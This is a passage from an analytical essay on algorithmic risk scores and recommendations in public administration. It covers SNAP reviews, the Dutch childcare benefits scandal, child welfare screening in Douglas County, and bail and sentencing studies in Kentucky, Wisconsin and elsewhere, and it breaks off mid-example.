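Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws partly on an investigation by Proof News, describes systems that several states are using or planning. Michigan's combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before the state approves a case. An eligibility specialist examines flagged cases more closely and makes the decision. Payment has not yet begun, so there is nothing to suspend, but a new applicant may have to wait longer for food money. Nevada's system gives possible errors in existing cases a risk score, and workers start with the highest. The state says the system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same software and expects it to be fully working by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for a machine learning system.

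The results so far are hard to judge. Michigan carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, less than nine dollars a review. Officials have not disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly. Nevada's supplier, SAS, reported that its software helped workers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Neither state's figures include a comparison with randomly chosen cases, so it is unclear whether workers found more with the software than they would have without it.

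The error rate that states want to reduce is also a questionable target. It counts overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful refusals of eligible people, which the government measures separately. A state could therefore improve its rate by asking for so much proof that some eligible families never receive benefits. Michigan has particular reason to be careful because its earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

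### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to score applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials for manual review. The model was self-learning and adjusted its risk indicators based on past results. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The newspaper Trouw later reported that low income also raised the score.

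The officials could see that the system had selected an application, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about what had produced the high score. An official who does not know why an application was flagged cannot check whether the suspicion is justified. She can only search the file for something wrong, and many things can be wrong in childcare paperwork.

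Small mistakes could ruin a family because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials also attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, the parents could not get an ordinary payment plan. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell deep into debt.

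The model did not select all of them. A separate anti-fraud team targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman examined one such operation in 2017 and found that the authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. The authority had stopped their payments before asking for evidence.

In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not citizenship, so the tax authority did not need the indicator. It had also kept records of about 1.4 million people's second nationality long after it should have deleted them. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

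In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, as well as the parliament that had passed such a strict law and the administrative judges who had upheld the all-or-nothing reading until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), examined Dutch anti-fraud policy more broadly and warned that such a scandal could happen again.

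The affair was only partly an algorithmic scandal, although people often describe it as one. A fairer model would have exposed fewer foreign parents to investigation, but the parents it did select would have faced the same law. The discrimination would have been less ruinous under a milder law, but still unacceptable. To judge how much harm a selection model can do, an agency has to look at what happens to people after they are selected, including those who are innocent but badly organised.

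### Ranking when there are few places

A model can concentrate investigations on one group even if nobody gives it a discriminatory input. DWP's 2024-25 assessment of its advances model found that the model referred claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals more often than was justified by the fraud caseworkers confirmed in those groups. The department could not test for disparities across most characteristics protected by equality law because too few claimants had answered its optional questionnaire. It still judged the model reasonable and proportionate and kept it in use, promising further improvements and tests.

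The design of a ranking matters as well as its accuracy. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of distributing a scarce public service. In hierarchical prioritisation, the agency serves the highest category first and moves down until its budget runs out. In weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the budget. Moon and Guha show that under a hierarchy, relative differences between groups can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike.

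Their examples are services that people want, such as housing, but the same arithmetic applies to investigations, which people would rather avoid. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and the model puts 80 people from group A and 20 from group B into its top category and everyone else into the lower one. The office checks the top category first, and picks at random within a category when it cannot check everybody in it.

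| Checks available | Group A checked | Group B checked | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 1.06 |
| 100 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4 |
| 50 | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4 |

In the last row, a member of group A is four times as likely to face a check, yet an office that reported only the difference in percentage points would describe that row and the first as equally fair. With a finer ranking, the very top might contain nobody from group B, and a small enough team would then investigate only group A.

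Under the weighted method, a person's chance of a check is *wB*/(*nW*), where *B* is the number of checks, *w* the weight of the person's category, *n* the number of people in it and *W* the sum of all the weights. Halving *B* halves everyone's chance and leaves the ratios between people's chances unchanged, provided no category has more checks than people. Fraud teams would resist the weighted method because it sends some of their staff to claims that are probably correct. A small random sample is a compromise that takes less staff time, and the office needs one anyway to find out what it is missing.

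### An experiment with case assignment in Peru

After an agency chooses its cases, it has to decide who will handle them. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested whether an algorithm could do this better than managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency's legal analysts prepare sanctions against firms that may have broken environmental rules. They generally have nine months from the notice of charges to finish a case before it lapses, unless the agency has extended the deadline.

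The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst, using each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected working time, as well as the analysts' capacity. The researchers then randomly chose 56 analysts to receive their lists, which covered 833 cases. For the other 39, the agency erased the lists, and managers distributed the remaining 572 cases as they thought best. Separately, the researchers randomised which cases displayed a suggested completion date.

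About 40 per cent of all cases were finished by the end of the year, and assignment by the algorithm rather than by managers lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only with controls for case and analyst characteristics. A test that reshuffled the assignments at random gave a p-value of 0.07. Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly among the cases that managers had assigned. Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or appeals.

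The managers knew things about their staff that were not in the agency's data, such as who wrote well, who knew a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure, and they seem to have used this knowledge. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to give a complex case to an experienced analyst than to another analyst, whereas the algorithm spread such cases almost evenly. The loss in timely completion also appears to come mostly from complex cases, although the difference by complexity was not significant in another of the researchers' tests.

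The algorithm was at an unusual disadvantage because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it assigned their cases without any information about them. The managers had fewer people than usual to consider, so they may have chosen more carefully. But Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India in which officials' own choice of targets also had value, which makes the result in Peru less surprising. They did not test letting managers change the algorithm's list, and they note that this might give different results.

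## How officials respond to scores and recommendations

An official who receives a score can defer to it, correct for what she thinks is wrong with it, consult it only as a formality or refuse to use it. Agencies' records rarely show which she did, because they contain the score and the decision but not her reasoning. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to recommend for investigation.

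### Inside the meetings in Douglas County

The county had recently introduced a model that scores, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of removal from home within two years. The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Those teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before they opened the score. The screen showed no recommended action. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings, and the teams spent about 12 minutes on each report.

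When the score agreed with the team's provisional decision, the caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone criticising such a score.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the caseworkers because they had to choose between investigating and dismissing. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal at each score, which was below 5 per cent for every score under 9 and reached 35 per cent at a score of 20. A team could have decided what chance of removal was high enough to justify an investigation and compared each case with it, but no team did so in the transcripts. One team that could not decide about a family opened the score, saw an 8 and found it no help. They seem to have read 8 as close to the middle of the scale, although it meant that removal was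 unlikely.

Teams discussed the score longest when it contradicted their own judgement. Caseworkers often had a number in mind before seeing the score, and some made a game of guessing it. In one meeting somebody guessed 8 and, after a colleague described the family's history as "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8". When the actual score surprised them, caseworkers usually attributed the disagreement to what they saw as defects in the model. They thought it gave too much weight to a family's past, or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and that it lacked information about the circumstances. In four cases they justified dismissing the score by noting that the family was already in touch with a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

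Some of these explanations were well founded. The model did not use the contents of the new report, so a newly reported injury could not raise the score, and the county had told staff this in a three-hour training session. Others were guesses. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, but the model had no data on them. The timing of the criticism is also suspicious, because a model that gives too much weight to the past does so in every case, including those where the team was pleased with the score. Whether the caseworkers were right to keep their own view depends instead on what later happened to the children.

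Eiermann and colleagues could identify only two decisions that the score changed, both from dismissal to further inquiry. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts on a child that might have been scratches. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said she was uncomfortable with setting it aside, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

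A statistical test also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but it is weak evidence because it covered so few reports. The estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half, or raising them by about 80 per cent. Even a clear link would not have proved that the scores influenced decisions, because the caseworkers and the model both used the family's history. The transcripts are more convincing, but they come from one county soon after it adopted the tool, and staff knew that researchers were recording them. In the larger trial that included these meetings, teams with access to the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, which fits the direction of the two changes.

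### Judges who ignore scores and judges who cite them

Unlike the caseworkers in Douglas County, who looked at the score, judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a tool that estimates the risk that a convicted person will offend again. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, who called the tool "boring" and "a non-thing". Pruss attributes this partly to county customs about the reports that judges receive before sentencing and to changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of opposition, and not to distrust of algorithms.

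In surveys, judges describe themselves as more receptive. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites a national survey in which 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment. But a judge who would have released a defendant anyway also matches a recommendation to release, so agreement could be high even if the recommendations had no influence.

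Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about hearings that typically last around five minutes. The judges have to clear a heavy caseload, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and defend their decisions to voters and newspapers. They cited scores selectively, often to justify harsher conditions when these pressures conflicted. A score cited in this way may have played no part in the judge's reasoning, although anyone reading the hearing record would think it had. Esthappan relied mainly on the judges' own accounts, so the interviews cannot show how often this happens.

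Scores do affect some decisions. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia after the state introduced risk assessment into sentencing for felonies, the more serious crimes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings: higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The lenient judges may still have accepted the predictions, since many judges think young people deserve more mercy even though they reoffend more often.

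### Two defensible scores for one applicant

These studies do not establish how much the exact score affects officials' decisions. An agency that trained its model on slightly different records would get different scores for many of the same people, and if officials followed the scores, the choice of records would decide some cases. Lee and colleagues tested this at a highly selective American university. The university may not be a public body, but its admissions officers also judge many people quickly on mixed evidence.

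The researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models differed only in their training data: one used the previous year's applicants and the other used the previous two years'. They were about equally accurate overall, yet they put 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. This avoided an ethical problem, because no applicant received a score that the researchers knew to be worse.

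When the models disagreed, showing the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues conclude that the results rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point.

Only about 4 per cent of the applicants in this group were admitted when officers saw the less favourable score, so an effect of one percentage point, at the top of the plausible range, would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment was also a mild test, because when the two scores differed, the average gap was only about two tenths of the ranking.

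The admissions officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have given them considerable weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The university described the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and never used it as a threshold or attached a recommended decision to it.

### What a recommendation added in Kentucky

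Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied what happened when Kentucky judges who already had access to risk predictions also began to receive recommendations based on them.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant, fills in a checklist and telephones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. In 2011 the checklist scored defendants from 0 to 24, adding points for things such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points by itself (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). The judge heard only whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

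In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the court employee a reason over the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

After the law, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail, meaning bail without a money requirement, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. This increase of about half suggests that the recommendations influenced bail decisions separately from the predictions behind them, which were already available before the law.

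Part of that increase may have come from judges hearing the risk level more often, because the law also made this previously optional information a compulsory part of the call. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright looked at cases close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points differ little from defendants with 14, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation. The estimated jump in lenient bail at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. The difference of 6.2 percentage points still combines the effect of the recommendation with any effect of judges hearing the risk level more often.

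The cut-off between low and moderate risk helps to separate these effects, because defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation. The jump there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the recommendation alone accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the high-risk cut-off received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near that cut-off.

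The evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which lasted less than three months because Kentucky had changed its checklist in March 2011. A second check makes the result more credible. Judges could see without a checklist that defendants with a minor charge and no checklist points were low-risk, yet lenient bail for this group still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. An earlier study that Albright cites found a similar effect for sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments. It used mistakes in the guideline calculations and found that sentences moved with the mistaken recommendations.

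The legislature's choice of 14 points as the cut-off was also a policy decision. About 90 per cent of defendants scored below it, although judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32 per cent. To keep the existing rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, using the same checklist and predictions.

Judges still often departed from the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent. Lenient bail rose by more, 15 points, but defendants can also get out of jail by paying. Some of those who gained lenient bail would probably have paid and gone home anyway, so the recommendation saved them money rather than time in jail. Esthappan adds that, according to earlier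 research, Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrative support for it waned.

### Protection from blame

Albright explains the Kentucky result by the personal consequences judges face for mistakes. As in child protection, one kind of mistake is much more visible than the other, because people notice when a released defendant commits a crime but cannot tell whether a jailed one would have behaved well. McKay points out that this imbalance may make officials harsher. A recommendation to release counteracts that pressure because the legislature that made the recommendation takes part of the blame for a bad outcome.

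In Albright's model, a judge who requires money bail escapes blame if the defendant pays and then misbehaves, because requiring money looks like the right decision in hindsight. Suppose a judge believes that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released without a money requirement, and counts the resulting public criticism as a loss of 10. The expected loss from lenient bail is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the judge requires money, there is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The judge therefore requires money. If the legislature then recommends release and the criticism the judge expects falls from 10 to 6, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The judge now chooses lenient bail, although the defendant's chance of misconduct has not changed.

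For the same reason, officials take a greater risk when they are lenient against a recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. In Douglas County, one team of caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to dismiss a case "because of the score", even though the county had told them the score did not require any particular action.

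The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not establish it, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Two other explanations would produce the same pattern. The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. It also made leniency the default. Judges had to state a reason for departing from it, and a small effort can matter in a call that lasts a few minutes. If respect for the law was the main cause, a recommendation from a software supplier would have less effect than one from a legislature. An agency could test this by varying who appears to have made the recommendation.

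Elections change how much judges have to fear from criticism. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. This pattern would be expected if judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves, but also if they simply become harsher before an election, since the recommendation in these cases is also the harsh choice.

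A recommendation seems to give officials limited protection from blame when the harsher option is not the recommended one. Esthappan describes another study by the same researchers, in which judges became more likely to make harsher decisions than the risk scores suggested after an unrelated defendant who had been released was arrested for a violent crime. A recommendation to release may protect judges less while a local crime is in the news.

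### The same recommendation, followed unevenly

Legislatures often adopt such tools to make decisions more uniform, but in Kentucky the same recommendation had a larger effect for white defendants than for Black defendants. An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it than Black defendants with the same recommendation.

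The checklist accounts for only part of the overall gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail even if every judge had followed the recommendation. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 points.

Most of the uneven effect came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the estimated effect of the law vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Their response was about 4 points smaller for every 10-percentage-point increase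 in that share.

Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from political blame. This would extend the argument about blame, but those counties may also have had more experienced judges or more contested elections. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out the analysis by race. Whatever made the judges respond differently, a Black defendant in one of these counties gained less from the law than a white defendant with the same score elsewhere, possibly without any judge treating the two races differently. An agency that checked each judge separately for bias could miss this disparity.

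### Overrides as a limited budget

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, argue that officials often have a limited number of overrides, so using one can leave fewer for later cases. A caseworker, for example, can move a homeless family from a shelter into better housing only if a place is free. Even where nothing physical is scarce, a manager may tolerate a few departures from the recommendations each month before asking questions.

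In the model, the default gives a place to the household in greatest need. Sometimes another household would gain more, and the official can use an override to give it the place instead. She knows how much good each override would do, but not which cases will come later. Using an override now leaves her one fewer for later cases, so she should use it only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it.

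Written out, she overrides when

Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

Here Δ is the gain from overriding now, *τ* is the number of periods left including this one, *k* is the number of overrides she still has, and *V* is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is the benefit one more override would add to her future decisions. It is a threshold like those in the previous sections, but it applies to the gain from an override rather than to the risk in the case, and it changes as time and overrides run out.

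Suppose an official can use one override over two periods. In each period, there is a half chance that an override would help, and when it would, the gain is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If she saves the override for the last period, her expected gain is ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 10) = 3, so her threshold in the first period is 3. She uses the override for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2, even though she knows the recommendation is wrong in that case. This policy yields 4.75 on average over both periods, compared with 4.5 if she uses the override the first time it would help.

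Longer versions of the same example show how the threshold moves.

| Periods left | Overrides left | Threshold | What she does with a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Overrides |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Passes it over |
| 3 | 1 | 4.75 | Passes it over |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 | Overrides |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Overrides |

The family with a gain of 2 gets a different answer depending on the date and on how many other families the official has already helped, even though nothing about the family has changed. The official would find it awkward to explain this to them.

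Pokharel and colleagues also prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often a perfectly rational official overrides. If the gains in the example were 2,000 and 10,000, the threshold would be 3,000 and she would make the same choices. The spread of the gains does affect how often she overrides. If they were 5 or 7 instead of 2 or 10, the average gain and the threshold would stay the same, but both gains would exceed the threshold, so she would override at the first opportunity. In general, an official should save her overrides if one would occasionally do enormous good, and use them early if her cases are all much alike.

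This affects how a manager should read override rates. When the official passes over a gain of 2, the record shows that she accepted the recommendation, even though she disagreed with it. A low override rate may mean that officials think the system is usually right, or that they think it is often wrong but save their objections for the worst cases. Asking officials to record disagreement even when they don't override would help managers distinguish between these two explanations.

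The model assumes a fixed limit on overrides and an official who can tell exactly how much good each one would do. But the Kentucky judges could override as often as they liked and could not know how a defendant would behave. The model fits better where an override uses up a bed or a place on a programme.

### Housing placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. They used their own judgement and had no algorithmic recommendation to override, so the researchers had to infer a baseline rule from the placements. They fitted a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the household, to predict where caseworkers usually sent each kind of household. They counted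 any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

Overrides varied with the number of places available. In the weeks after more households had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. A typical increase in departures, about four households in a week, was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of such a placement. It was also associated with 10 per cent higher odds of placing a household in transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter, although the evidence for this is weaker. When shelter places opened up instead, the pattern reversed.

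The model predicts this, since an override has less of a downside when a place is free. Almost any account of scarce housing would predict it too, and Pokharel and colleagues treat it only as a check on consistency. The inferred rule is a further difficulty, because the tree used facts about households but not the number of free beds. If caseworkers in St. Louis normally offered transitional housing whenever a place was open, they were following their usual rule on days when the data show them overriding it.

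Overrides were also more common early in the week and early in the federal budget year. The odds were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other working days, and about 40 per cent lower in December than in October. This pattern would fit officials who use their overrides early because they expect no dramatic case later. It may also have arisen because households that had waited through the weekend were in worse shape by Monday and more of them needed something other than the usual placement. The records do not show how much any household gained from its placement, so they cannot be used to determine whether caseworkers were rationing overrides or responding to the needs of each household.

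## Do officials with algorithms decide better than either alone?

Agencies that give officials a score usually hope that the official and the algorithm will decide better together than either would alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, divides this issue into three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people make better decisions when they have it.

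The tools that courts use predict offending only moderately well. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. A court cannot tell from these figures whether to prefer the tool, because an experienced judge might predict just as well.

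Some algorithms appear to predict better than judges. In the best-known study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 per cent risk. In a simulation, their algorithm cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. But no judge used this algorithm, so the study could not test whether judges would decide better with it. They might ignore it or override it in the wrong cases.

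A tool that predicts worse than officials could still help them by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked. People may also predict better with a tool than without it, but still worse than the tool alone. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than participants who did not, but worse than the algorithm.

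### The missing outcomes

Comparing judges with an algorithm is hard because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge detains 20 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 she releases miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm that also detained 20 would have picked ten of the same people and ten others. Because the judge released those ten others, we know how many of them were among the 12 failures, for example four. The algorithm would have prevented those four, leaving eight, but it would also have released ten people whom the judge detained. If one of them had failed, the algorithm's total would have been nine, and if seven had, it would have been 15, compared with the judge's 12.

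Researchers sometimes fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This assumption fails when judges detain people because of private information, meaning facts about a case that the judge has and the algorithm lacks. For example, a judge who learns that a defendant has threatened a witness may detain him despite a low score. Defendants like him are probably more dangerous than released defendants with the same score, so the assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is.

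### Bail judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

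Defendants arrested at the same time and place in this city were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants on average. Some judges were much more lenient than others. If a judge released every defendant with a score below some cut-off, the share who misbehaved would show how all such defendants behave, including those whom stricter judges detain. Almost no judge does exactly this, but many come close, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for these defendants against the share of those released who misbehaved, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

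They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. In symbols,

Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm).

Here *M*(judge) is the rate of misconduct among the defendants whom the judge released, and *M*(algorithm) is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides only because she is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers still ranks defendants as the algorithm does, so her Δ*M* is zero. Δ*M* is positive if her ranking is worse than the algorithm's and negative if it is better.

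On average Δ*M* was 2.4 percentage points, so the judges' overrides raised misconduct by about 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This last figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 41 to 97 per cent.

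The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. It depends on extending the lines correctly, but the researchers also tried extending them only as far as the most lenient judge and making the assumption most favourable to the judges about everybody else. The share of judges who did worse was still 87 per cent. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could only have placed that share between 0 and 98 per cent. The judges might also have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but the share was 91 per cent when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost.

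According to the paper, if the city had released everybody, 14.7 per cent would have misbehaved, a lower rate than the 15.9 per cent among the people whom the judges actually released. Total misbehaviour would still have been higher, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants. About 13 of every 100 people arrested went on to misbehave, and nearly 15 would have done so if everybody had been released.

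### The judges who did better

Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, so the better judges were not simply lucky. They did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

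To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges and another to imitate the weaker ones, using only facts that the algorithm also used. The two models performed almost identically. But the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

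The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that did predict misconduct. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not detectably change.

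Some of the weaker judges' errors may have arisen after the decision. These judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges for defendants with the same score, and the study counted defendants who could not pay as detained. When a judge sets money bail, release depends partly on whether the defendant can pay, which may have little to do with risk.

A court could not reliably use these findings to pick out the best tenth of its judges, who would be allowed to override the algorithm while the rest followed it, because Angelova and colleagues found the estimates for individual judges too imprecise. Their generously defined "high-skill" group consisted of all the judges whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. A court could more safely use the findings in training, for instance by teaching judges to ask what a defendant can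 afford before setting money bail.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Every judge in that city had the algorithm, so the study could not test whether it had improved their decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial that could test this. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

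With random assignment, researchers can measure a change in errors without knowing what the people given cash bail would have done. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the tool and 1,000 without, with these results.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, behaved | 600 | 595 |
| Cash bail, outcome on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 265 |

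Random assignment should have put about the same number of people who would misbehave on a signature bond into each group. If ten fewer of them received a signature bond when the judge had the tool, then ten more must have received cash bail. For the same reason, five more people who would have behaved must have received cash bail needlessly. The tool therefore prevented ten errors and caused five, and we can work this out without knowing how many of the 250 or the 265 people given cash bail would have misbehaved.

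In the real trial, the tool made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors of either kind, for any of the three risks. This was partly because it changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen them and in about 75 per cent when the judge had. If the tool only ever moved decisions towards its recommendations, it changed about one in eighteen.

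Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done by itself. The trial had no cases that the tool decided alone, so they could calculate only a range for the difference in errors. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it, and for violent crime it would have made more errors overall. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was also too harsh. Current models are much more capable, so the Llama 3 result is weak evidence about them.

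### How both results can hold

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, but the judge in Wisconsin did better than hers. Much of this disagreement may come from how the researchers compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the tool's recommendations as they stood. Their tool was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, whereas she demanded it in about 25 per cent when she decided without the tool.

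An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 defendants, 20 would misbehave if released.

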